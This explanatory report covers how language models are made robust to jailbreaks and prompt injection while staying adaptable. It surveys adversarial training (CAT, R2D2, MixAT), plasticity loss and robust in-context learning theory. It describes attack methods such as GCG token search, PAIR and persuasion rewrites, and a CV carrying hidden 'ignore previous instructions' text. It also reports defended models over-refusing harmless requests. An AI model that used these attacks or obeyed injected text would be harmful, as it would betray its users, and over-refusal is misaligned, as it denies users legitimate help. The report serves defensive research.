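# Keeping language models robust to adversarial inputs while they adapt to new ones

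## What robustness and adaptability mean for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse requests they consider harmful. People who want harmful answers, or just want the model to misbehave, look for inputs that get around this further training. Robustness is how well the model keeps its intended behaviour under a stated class of such inputs.

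The same model also has to be adaptable, meaning that it can handle uses its developers didn't foresee. Users ask unusual questions, paste in a few examples of a task and expect the model to continue, or train it further on their own data. Adaptability can conflict with robustness, because an easy way to make a model harder to manipulate is to make it respond less to its input, and a model is useful mostly because it responds to its input. How often the two conflict is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the attack and the kind of learning tested.

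### Inputs built to cause failure

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. In the classic cases, someone alters an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the image correctly now gets it wrong. Similarly, a program that sorts film reviews might file "a dreadful film" under unfavourable but "a dreadfull film" under favourable, because the misspelling breaks the word into unfamiliar tokens.

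Measuring robustness to slight changes in the input requires a definition of "slight." In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) lets the attacker use any altered text x′ whose distance from the original x is at most ε. The distance might be the number of swapped tokens, the number of edits including insertions and deletions, or the difference in meaning. The choice matters a good deal because a careful paraphrase can change nearly every word while keeping the meaning.

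A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. As a harmless example, suppose a bookshop's assistant has instructions never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. It refuses when a customer asks outright, but gives the name when the customer asks for a short play in which the inspector reads out the confession.

In prompt injection, an attacker, who need not be the user, hides instructions in material that the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate has put invisible text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The model may well comply, because it receives the recruiter's request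 and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. Injected text also need not be a small change to an existing input. As Maloyan points out, it exploits the model's ability to follow instructions, so the weakness is hard to separate from the useful skill.

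A multimodal model is a language model that also accepts images, sound or video, usually through a separate component. For images, this component is the vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors the language model can use. Each additional type of input is another way to attack the model. Pixels are also easier to tamper with than words because, unlike words, they can be changed by tiny amounts.

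### Training against the worst case

The standard remedy is adversarial training: train on inputs altered to maximise the model's loss, so that it learns to behave correctly on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} L(\theta;\, x',\, y)\Big]$$

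θ stands for the weights, x for an input drawn from the training data 𝒟, and y for the correct output. The loss L is large when the model does badly. The set 𝒮(x), or 𝒮 for short, contains every altered version x′ that the attacker may substitute for x. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches 𝒮 for the version that gives the highest loss. The outer step then updates the weights to lower the loss on that version.

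For example, the review sorter might have a loss of 0.2 on an unaltered review, and three permitted misspellings might raise it to 0.4, 0.9 and 2.3. The inner step picks the misspelling that gives 2.3, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. A different misspelling may then cause the highest loss, so the search starts again.

For images, the inner search usually changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves the image back into 𝒮 if it has left, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues used this method to train one network that kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried, and another that kept 46% on small colour photographs. They also found that robust networks needed considerably more capacity than ordinary ones.

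The usual justification for training on the worst case is Danskin's theorem, which requires the true maximum, but the search finds only an approximate one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges this gap and reports that the method still works well in practice, at least against the kind of change used in training. This limit is serious for language models, because their attackers do not keep to one kind of change. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that practitioners tend to stop the search early, and that a poor result can push the weights in a misleading direction. Robustness can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves for one mathematical model that this can happen even with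 unlimited data.

The choice of 𝒟 matters as much as the choice of 𝒮. If 𝒟 contains only harmful requests and y is always a refusal, a model that refuses every prompt solves the problem perfectly. To keep the model helpful, the training data must include harmless examples or the objective must include an extra term.

### Four kinds of adaptability

The best-known form of adaptability is answering unfamiliar but harmless requests. A model trained heavily against disguised requests for violence may learn to treat certain words as dangerous in any context, and then refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. It has become more robust to the disguises but less useful to a programmer with a harmless question.

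Models can also learn from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a shop pastes in ten customer messages, each marked "blue" or "green" under a private scheme in which "blue" means "urgent", and the model works out how to mark the eleventh. Attackers use the same ability when they fill a prompt with examples of bad behaviour for the model to continue. A developer could weaken that attack by training the model to discount examples that conflict with its habits, but this could also stop it from learning the shop's scheme, which conflicts with those habits too. Even a defence that preserves in-context learning may make the model need more examples. In Kumano's model, robust prediction takes more examples in the prompt than ordinary prediction does to come equally close to the best achievable error.

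Learning through weight updates lasts after the prompt is gone. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, often for a particular task or field. A popular and efficient form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model uses W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 needs only 65,536, about 0.4% as many. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts in its house format. If the developer has added a defence that keeps the weights close to their original, safe values, the model's refusals stay intact, but the weights may be unable to move far enough to learn the format.

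Finally, the defence itself has to adapt, since attackers keep finding new methods. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can keep rephrasing. Training for robustness can slow this adaptation because it takes more computation. If the inner search takes ten steps, each requiring a forward and backward pass through the network, then one update of the weights takes about eleven such passes, where ordinary training needs one. A developer who lengthens the search to resist today's attacks better will take longer to retrain the model when somebody discovers a new attack, such as writing requests in verse.

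### Keeping robustness and keeping the ability to learn

People often conflate two questions about fine-tuning: whether a model stays robust after further learning, and whether robust training leaves it able to learn.

They call for different experiments. To find out whether robustness survives, a researcher attacks the robust model, fine-tunes it on something new, and attacks it again. To find out whether it can still learn, the researcher needs a comparison: fine-tune the robust model and an ordinary twin on the same data for the same number of steps, and see which does better on the new task. A good result on one test implies little about the other. A model with frozen weights keeps all its robustness and learns nothing, while a model that overwrites itself at every opportunity may learn quickly and lose its safeguards. (The loss need not involve bad intent, since fine-tuning on harmless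 data can erode safeguards too.)

Continual learning is the study of networks that learn one task after another. *FIRE* (2026) defines stability as preserving earlier knowledge when new data arrives, and plasticity as adapting effectively to new tasks, and notes that more of one often means less of the other. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) found that networks easily lose the robustness gained from well-designed defences when they learn new tasks. Its remedy projects each weight update to protect behaviour on earlier tasks. As the number of protected directions grows, the network keeps more of its robustness but may become less able to learn anything new, which the paper lists as a limitation.

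Loss of plasticity is the decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks. It is distinct from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it acquires new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, demonstrated it with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made 2,000 small tasks from the photographs. In each task, the network trained on 600 pictures from each of two classes of object and then had to tell the classes apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a simple linear network. The pairs of classes came in random order, so the later tasks were no harder, and accuracy fell because the network had become worse at learning.

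Language models show the effect too, at least small ones. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (that is, weights, leaving out the table that represents tokens) on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens at each turn. After every full round they took a copy of the model and measured how efficiently it learned Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation. Models of every size eventually got worse at this, the larger ones later. The fitted rule is

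$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\, P^{\,0.8269}$$

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of turns before the decline sets in. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so scale postpones the problem without removing it. The effect was small, though, and differences between the languages often obscured it. Any claim about models of commercial size is an extrapolation.

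How suddenly the tasks change also matters. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) distinguish a reduced ability to fit new training data from a reduced ability to generalise to unseen data, and find much less plasticity loss when tasks change gradually. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues still saw a decline without any task changes, when they mixed the eight languages evenly throughout training. But their 27-million-parameter model fell below its first Vietnamese result after 475 billion tokens with the even mixture, compared with 320 billion with the rotation. Abrupt changes probably speed up the loss without being its only cause.

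These plasticity studies all concern ordinary training, without adversarial attacks. They show that networks can lose the ability to learn, and they offer ways to measure this decline. Whether adversarial training also causes it has to be tested separately for each defence.

### Attack success rate, over-refusal and clean performance

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that yield a harmful answer. Whether a tester counts attempts or requests can change the figure a great deal. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and 50 attempts succeed, each on a different request, the rate is 5% by attempts and 50% by requests. The figure also depends on who is attacking. Kumano recalls that some of the less computationally demanding defences seemed robust but failed under stronger attacks. Careful evaluations therefore include adaptive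 attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Testers usually measure it with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the question about the frozen process. Clean performance is how well a model does on inputs that no attacker has altered, for example the share of questions it answers correctly on a mathematics test.

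A model that answered every prompt with "I can't help with that" would have an attack success rate of zero by either way of counting, and no adaptive attack could raise it. Maloyan computes empirical robustness as one minus the attack success rate, so this model would score a perfect 1. It would also have an over-refusal rate of 100% and get nothing right on the mathematics test. Nobody would deploy such a model, but it is easy to produce a milder version by accident. If a defence cuts attack success from 40% to 10% while over-refusal climbs from 5% to 35%, some of the apparent robustness may just be the result of more frequent refusals.

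The three figures together still don't measure most of adaptability. A defended model can keep its mathematics score and answer the question about the frozen process, yet need twice as many examples to learn the shop's colour scheme, or fail to learn the law firm's format. To detect this, a researcher has to teach the same new task to the model with and without the defence, and compare the results.

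## Robust pretraining followed by learning from clean examples

Comparing how a defended and an undefended model learn the same new task is expensive with real language models. Kumano makes the comparison in a mathematical model small enough to solve. A developer trains a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) once to resist altered inputs across many small classification tasks. A user then puts ordinary examples of a new task in the prompt, and the model labels one more input, which an attacker may have changed. Kumano proves that with enough layers, training tasks and examples, the error under attack approaches the lowest that any classifier could reach, even with full knowledge of the task. The weights stay fixed after pretraining, so the user gets robustness on the new task without repeating adversarial training.

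### The tasks and the attacker

Every task has two classes, with labels +1 and −1 equally likely. To make an input x, Kumano draws a vector a of d numbers from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, multiplies it by the label y, and rotates the result with a matrix U:

$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

The two classes therefore form two Gaussian clouds on opposite sides of the origin, which is why the literature calls this a Gaussian mixture. All tasks have the same μ and Σ, but each has its own random rotation. The signal is the same in every new task but lies in different directions, which the model has to find from N labelled examples in the prompt.

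The attacker may add any vector of length at most ρ (ε√d in Kumano's notation) to the query, the input that the model has to label. The examples stay clean. The radius ρ must be smaller than the length of μ, since otherwise the attacker could cancel the difference between the class centres.

### The best rule with and without an attacker

For a task with known μ and Σ, the best classifier is linear: it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and takes the sign. Leave the rotation aside and call the weights h. The score times the true label is then a normal variable with mean μᵀh and variance hᵀΣh, and the answer is right when it is positive. An attacker who knows h does the most damage by moving the query directly against it, which lowers that product by ρ‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The accuracy under attack is therefore

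$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top h-\rho\,\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma h}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Without an attacker, ρ is zero and the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ. If the features are independent, this divides each feature's mean by its variance, so a faint but very steady feature can get a large weight. With an attacker, setting the derivative of the fraction to zero and choosing a convenient scale for h gives μ = Σh + (ρ/‖h‖)h. Writing τ for ρ/‖h‖ turns this into

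$$h=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \tau\,\lVert h\rVert=\rho$$

The robust rule therefore adds τ to every variance before dividing by it. This prevents a feature from getting an enormous weight only because its variance is low, and the effect grows with the attacker's radius.

A small example shows the drawback. The example is mine, not Kumano's, and I calculated its figures from the formulas above. The first feature has mean 1 and variance 1. The second has mean 0.5 and variance 1/16, so it is smaller on average but more reliable, with a mean two standard deviations from zero instead of one. If the attack radius is 5/9, τ is 0.5.

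| Rule | Weights, up to scale | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rule, Σ⁻¹μ | (1, 8) | 98.7% | 59.2% |
| Robust rule, (Σ+τI)⁻¹μ | (3, 4) | 94.3% | 75.9% |
| First feature only | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 67.2% |

The clean rule gets four fifths of its average score from the second feature. The attacker can shift that feature by about 0.55, more than its mean of 0.5, so under attack it favors the wrong class on average. The robust rule gets three fifths of its average score from the first feature, whose mean is too large for this attacker to cancel. Compared with the clean rule, its accuracy is 4.4 percentage points lower on clean inputs and 16.7 points higher under attack. It still uses the second feature, and the last row of the table shows that discarding that feature would lower accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack.

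In Kumano's model, more data never removes this loss of accuracy as long as there is an attacker and the directions that carry the signal have at least two different variances. If these directions all have the same variance, adding τ rescales every weight equally. The clean and robust rules then make identical predictions, so robustness does not reduce accuracy.

### How the transformer arrives at the robust rule

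Attention lets a transformer combine information from different positions in the prompt. Ordinary transformers pass the attention scores through softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights adding up to one. Linear transformers skip this step, which makes them much easier to analyse. In Kumano's version the prompt is a table with one column per example, the labels in the bottom row, and a blank where the query's label should go. Each layer computes averages over the examples and uses them to update the blank.

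In the proof's construction, given many examples, one layer can score the query with weights proportional to μ. It estimates μ by multiplying each example by its label and averaging the results. A second layer adds a term in Σμ, a third adds a term in Σ²μ, and so on. The robust rule is a combination of the first r of these vectors, where r is the number of different variances among the directions that carry the signal. This is why the depth condition requires the number of layers L to be at least r.

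In the two-feature example, r is 2. Up to scale, the clean rule is 17μ − 16Σμ and the robust rule is 25μ − 16Σμ, so a two-layer model needs both μ and Σμ for each rule, but in different proportions. A model that used only μ would weight the features 2 to 1 and get 89.3% on clean inputs and 73.4% under attack.

*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) had already argued for this approach using a single-layer transformer. In each of its pretraining tasks, one feature always equals the label and the others are only weakly related to it. The reliable feature differs from task to task, so a fixed linear classifier can be robust on one task but not on all of them. The adversarially trained transformer can pick out the reliable features of a new task from clean examples, unless fragile features vastly outnumber them.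 However, the analysis only bounds the average margin (the score times the true label), which can be good even when many answers are wrong. The newer proof deals with the error rate directly and allows features of any strength.

Its first theorem shows that a deep enough linear transformer has one setting of the weights that works for every rotation. With this setting, the error under attack exceeds the best possible by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of examples. The theorem leaves open whether training would find this setting.

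A second theorem addresses that. If adversarial training on T tasks reaches the lowest possible training loss, with some limit on the size of the weights, the excess error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

The first term depends on pretraining and the second on the prompt, so a user cannot make up for too few pretraining tasks by adding more examples to the prompt. Real training may also stop short of the lowest loss. Kumano addresses this only partly, by proving that an idealised form of gradient descent converges in a two-layer model when r is at most 2 and only one matrix is trainable.

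As in the two-feature example, standard pretraining falls short because it teaches the transformer to build the clean rule Σ⁻¹μ. More tasks and examples only help it build that rule more precisely. When r is at least 2, the clean rule differs from the robust one, and a fixed gap in robust error remains however much data the developer and the user supply.

Kumano also trained ten-layer linear transformers on simulated tasks with 100 features, ten of which carried signal, each with a different variance. Pretraining used 1,000 tasks. Each row of the following table gives the number of examples per prompt in both pretraining and testing. Accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs.

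| Examples per prompt | Standard training, clean | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6 | 63.5 | 84.8 | 67.8 |
| 50 | 95.1 | 52.8 | 92.4 | 75.5 |
| 100 | 98.0 | 45.1 | 93.6 | 76.6 |
| 500 | 98.7 | 39.6 | 94.1 | 77.5 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 45.1 | 94.0 | 77.6 |

With ten examples, the adversarially trained model is no less accurate than the standard model on clean inputs. It falls behind only once there are enough examples to learn the task well. The standard model tends to become less robust as it learns more, which fits the theory, because a better estimate of the clean rule puts more weight on the fragile features. The trend isn't smooth, though, and the standard model's accuracy under attack varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation at 50 examples was 20.6 points).

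### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Researchers disagreed about the same question for image classifiers well before anyone asked it about in-context learning. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the conflict can come from the data, in which case better training would not remove it. Their example has one strong feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. Averaging the weak features cancels their noise and gives more than 99% accuracy. With 10,000 weak features, each needs a mean of only 0.03 in the direction of the correct class. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse all of those means while barely changing the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

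They prove that this hurts every classifier. If the strong feature agrees with the label with probability p, a classifier with an error rate of δ on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p is 0.95, a classifier that gets 99% of clean inputs right gets at most 19% right under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right both on clean inputs and under attack. The average of the weak features acts like the second feature in the worked example above, because it has a small mean and a much smaller variance.

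Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images don't look like this. They measured the smallest distance between pictures of different classes in four standard image collections, defining distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. In the training set of CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, the closest such pair is 0.212 apart, while published attacks usually change pixel values by at most 0.031. In the other three collections, the smallest distance was also more than twice the usual limit on attacks, after the researchers excluded a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

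If the classes are at least 2r apart (r is a distance here, unrelated to Kumano's r), a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It gives each picture the label of the nearest class, and an attacker who moves a picture by less than r leaves it nearer to its own class than to any other. Tsipras and colleagues' example doesn't meet this condition. Its two classes overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and Gaussian distributions have no boundaries.

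The disagreement is thus mostly about whether inputs from different classes come within the attacker's reach of each other. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements on the pictures they have don't settle this for every possible picture, but they make a good case that the conflict is not inevitable on these benchmarks. However, constructing the classifier in their proof requires knowing the full extent of every class, which no training set provides. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an ordinary learner always reaches perfect accuracy on clean inputs, and proves that even these two facts do not guarantee that a learner can find the robust classifier from data.

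Yang and colleagues blame training methods for the accuracy that robust networks lose on clean pictures, mainly because these networks do much worse on new pictures than on the ones they trained on. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network got 99.8% of its training pictures right but only 83.5% of the test pictures, while an ordinary network got 93.8% of the test pictures right. Adding dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, helped in several cases. On photographed house numbers, it raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%. At least part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the training method, although the ordinary network was still more accurate on clean pictures.

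Later work hasn't closed the gap in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with published results for ordinary ones. Where figures existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust versions were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the benchmark. Only two robust models beat their matched baselines, by about 0.4 points each. The gap could come from an unavoidable conflict between robustness and clean accuracy or from a long-standing weakness in training methods, and these results don't show which.

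There are also theoretical limits on how much accuracy a classifier can lose by being made robust. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider classifiers flexible enough to draw almost any boundary between two classes. They show that, for an attack radius ε, the robust boundary lies within a distance of order √ε of the ideal one, or of order ε if the ideal boundary is regular enough. This is reassuring for weak attacks, but less informative about accuracy when many inputs lie close to the boundary, or when the attacker is as strong as in the two-feature example, where the radius is about half the distance from the origin to a class centre.

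Kumano's theorem falls on Tsipras and colleagues' side of this dispute because of its assumptions. It assumes Gaussian distributions that overlap everywhere, so there is no separation for a better method to exploit. The loss of accuracy does follow from the model, but it is weak evidence that a language model must lose accuracy too.

### More examples in the prompt

The second drawback is that robust prediction needs more examples, which directly limits adaptability. The 1/N rate doesn't show this because it leaves out a constant that depends on the number of features and the strength of the attack. Kumano also proves how the required number of examples grows with d, the number of features, when the length of μ grows like √d and the attacker can cancel nearly all of it. In this setting, once d is large enough, a single example is enough to get within a fixed distance of the best possible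 clean error. Getting equally close to the best possible robust error takes a number of examples proportional to √d, whatever the model's depth.

A numerical example shows why, using this report's own arithmetic again, for the simple rule that averages the labelled examples. Suppose there are 10,000 features with variance 1, the class centres are 100 units from the origin, and an attacker can move the query by 99. A single example contains about as much noise as signal, so the rule it gives points about 45 degrees away from the right direction. This hardly matters on clean inputs, which still fall on the correct side by about 71 standard deviations on average. Under attack, the same rule gets almost everything wrong. Even the ideal direction leaves a margin of only one standard deviation under attack, enough for 84% accuracy, and small errors in direction reduce that margin. With 100 examples,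 the averaging rule gets about 69% under attack, and with 1,000 about 83%.

The theorem extends an older result about training sets to prompts. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes a Gaussian task that can be learned from one training example if only clean inputs matter, but the classifier needs significantly more examples to resist attack. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) puts that number at order √d or more. The requirement is harder to meet in a prompt, because a prompt has a maximum length and somebody usually has to write it.

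It is unclear how much this matters outside the extreme case. In the ten-layer experiment, the attacker's radius was 0.8 and the length of μ was about 1.96, so most of the signal survived the attack. Between 50 and 1,000 examples, the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, while the standard model's clean accuracy rose by 3.3. Kumano calls the results qualitatively consistent with the theorem, but they are weak evidence that the robust model needs many more examples. A user who faces a weaker attacker may barely notice the difference.

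### From Gaussian clouds to jailbreaks

The linear attention is probably the least worrying of the simplifications, because adversarial training also improved robustness and reduced clean accuracy in models without it. Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention to distinguish two kinds of picture using 50 examples of each, and tested them on classes absent from pretraining. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, it raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. However, the attacker changed a compressed numerical summary of each picture rather than its pixels, and the networks were tiny by the standards of language models.

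The assumption that all tasks share one mean and one covariance is more restrictive. Each task has a new rotation, but the strengths and variances of the underlying features stay the same, so pretraining can determine in advance how cautious the rule should be. Language model tasks such as sorting complaints and finishing a poem differ by much more than a rotation. Kumano leaves tasks with their own means and covariances to future work, along with non-Gaussian data. The proofs are also very recent, and Kumano says that generative AI tools supplied critical ingredients for them, though Kumano reports having checked every proof independently.

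The examples in the prompt have to be clean as well, and there is evidence that in-context learning is fragile when they are not. According to Kumano, *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) showed that altering the examples could make a transformer output any value for a clean query. Adversarial training on altered prompts improved the robustness of the paper's eight-layer models. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies correctly labelled examples that resemble the query but belong to the other class, which can also disrupt the prediction. Kumano's guarantee does not cover attacks through the examples, such as a prompt full of harmful answers for a language model to imitate.

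The guarantee also doesn't cover most other jailbreaks, such as a refused question rewritten as a stage play, because any radius large enough to include them would also affect harmless requests. The separation that Yang and colleagues found in images is also doubtful for text, at least if distance means the number of changed words. "How do I kill this process?" and "How do I kill this person?" differ by one word, but a model should answer the first and refuse the second. Theorists have found a closer link to language models by using in-context learning theory to analyse continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors that represent tokens.

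Kumano's models always choose between two labels, so these results don't measure over-refusal or the quality of open-ended answers. The results also don't cover fine-tuning, because the weights never change after pretraining. Kumano says the practical value of robust pretraining at the scale of modern models is unknown, and hopes that organisations with enough computing power will test it.

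## Adversarial training of text models

Kumano's attacker can push an input a tiny distance in any direction. People who attack a chatbot have to type whole tokens, so their attacks are slow to find and adversarial training takes a lot of compute. Researchers have greatly reduced that compute by perturbing the vectors that represent tokens instead of the tokens themselves. The resulting models resist many standard jailbreaks but tend to refuse far more harmless requests. The studies that produced these models did not test whether they had become worse at learning.

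### Why text attacks are slow to find

Suppose an attacker may add 20 tokens to the end of a refused request, and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible endings. The attacker can't follow the gradient as they could with pixels, because tokens have no in-between values. They can only use it to choose which replacements to try.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack from 2023, uses the gradient in this way. The attacker puts filler text after the request and chooses a harmful answer for the model to produce. The attacker then uses the gradient to find token swaps that should make this answer more likely, tries a few hundred of them, keeps the best one and repeats the process. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 rounds of 512 candidates for testing, or 256,000 evaluations of the model for a single request. Adversarial training has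 to repeat the search as the weights change.

Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless trained a model this way in 2024, using a much shorter search. They called the method R2D2 and published it with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that most of the later studies use for testing.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers. Unlike the token, the embedding can change by tiny amounts. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) used this to adapt the image method to text, and called the result continuous adversarial training (CAT).

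For each harmful request x, the training data contain a harmful answer h and a safe answer s, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The inner step adds a small vector to every embedding in the request, at most 5% to 10% as long as the model's average embedding. It takes ten gradient steps to find the perturbation δ that makes h most likely. The outer step then updates the weights θ to minimise

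$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,s,h)}\Big[\underbrace{\log p_\theta(h\mid e(x)+\delta)}_{\text{unsafe answer}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(s\mid e(x)+\delta)}_{\text{safe answer}}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{(u,a)}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(a\mid u)}_{\text{ordinary usefulness}}\Big]$$

where e(x) stands for the embeddings of the request, and u and a are a question and answer from a large set of ordinary conversations.

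Raising the probability of the safe answer under attack from 1% to 90% lowers the second term from 4.6 to 0.1, leaving little more to gain. The first term has no lower limit, so cutting the probability of the harmful answer from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss by another 6.9, although no user would notice the difference. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore add cut-offs that stop training from lowering either of these terms too far. The loss includes the third term because Mazeika and colleagues found that a model trained without it can end up refusing everything. This term protects the model's behavior on the kinds of content in the conversations, but Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that training on those conversations may shift the model's predictions on unrelated tasks.

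The perturbed embeddings usually match no token, so no user could type them, and it was unclear whether training a model to resist them would help against attacks written in real text. It helped for all five models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters, although one attack still often succeeded against two of them. The perturbations seem to be responsible, because the same kind of fine-tuning without them did not make a model more robust.

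CAT needs far less computation than R2D2, though the size of the saving depends on the measure. R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the network to produce one adversarial example, and CAT needs 20. Over the whole of training, Xhonneux and colleagues report a saving of at least 299 times for CAPO, their variant of CAT that needs no ordinary conversations, and their totals for CAT imply a factor of about 700. The ratio is much smaller when measured by the cost of machine time. Dékány and colleagues estimate that training a 7-billion-parameter model costs about $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2.

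### A flaw in earlier evaluations

Chat models take input in a template, a fixed format that marks where each turn of the conversation begins and ends. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that earlier evaluations used this template when testing safety but not when testing usefulness. A real service can't switch the template off for harmless users. With the template on, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests, a problem that didn't show up in the usual knowledge tests.

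The R2D2 model had partly learned to refuse requests because of their style. Harmful training requests tend to be blunt commands, and the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Polite wording also got it to answer a request for bomb-making instructions, so the habit harmed both usefulness and robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity to style in their own models, but these refused far fewer harmless requests. To measure the problem, they wrote 40 harmless questions in the same blunt style, a test they call Harmless.

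Attack success rates were also unreliable. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewording a request until the target complies. Xhonneux and colleagues report that it succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. When Dékány and colleagues attacked published versions of the two models, they got 7.5% and 42.5%, which reverses the ranking. They attacked the CAT model twice more with different random seeds and got 17.5% and 5%. Both groups used only 40 requests because attacks take a lot of compute, but a single run of a randomised attack on 40 requests is too noisy to rank two defences.

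### MixAT

CAT's perturbations stay close to the original request, while many real jailbreaks rewrite it completely. For example, a customer who wants the bookshop's assistant to name the murderer might write that her book club meets tonight and she hasn't had time to finish the novel. Training on rewritten requests alone has the opposite weakness. When Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B this way, rewritten requests succeeded only 2.5% of the time, but GCG still succeeded 55%.

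MixAT rewrites the request first and then perturbs the embeddings of the new version. The set of permitted inputs is

$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{\,e(r)+\delta \;:\; r\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where R(x) contains the rewritten versions of x and ε is the largest permitted perturbation. The rewrites come from PAP, an attack in which a language model rephrases the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. By default, about half the training batches perturb rewritten requests and half perturb plain ones. The three loss terms are of the same kind as CAT's.

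Adding the perturbation to the rewritten text works better than training on the two attacks separately. With the default mixture on Zephyr-7B, separate training left 22.5% of harmful requests open to at least one attack, and the combination left 15%. Training also works better when it keeps generating new attacks against the current weights. When Dékány and colleagues prepared all the attacks in advance against the original model, the share of requests open to at least one attack rose to 25% on Zephyr-7B, and from 25% to more than 50% on Llama3-8B.

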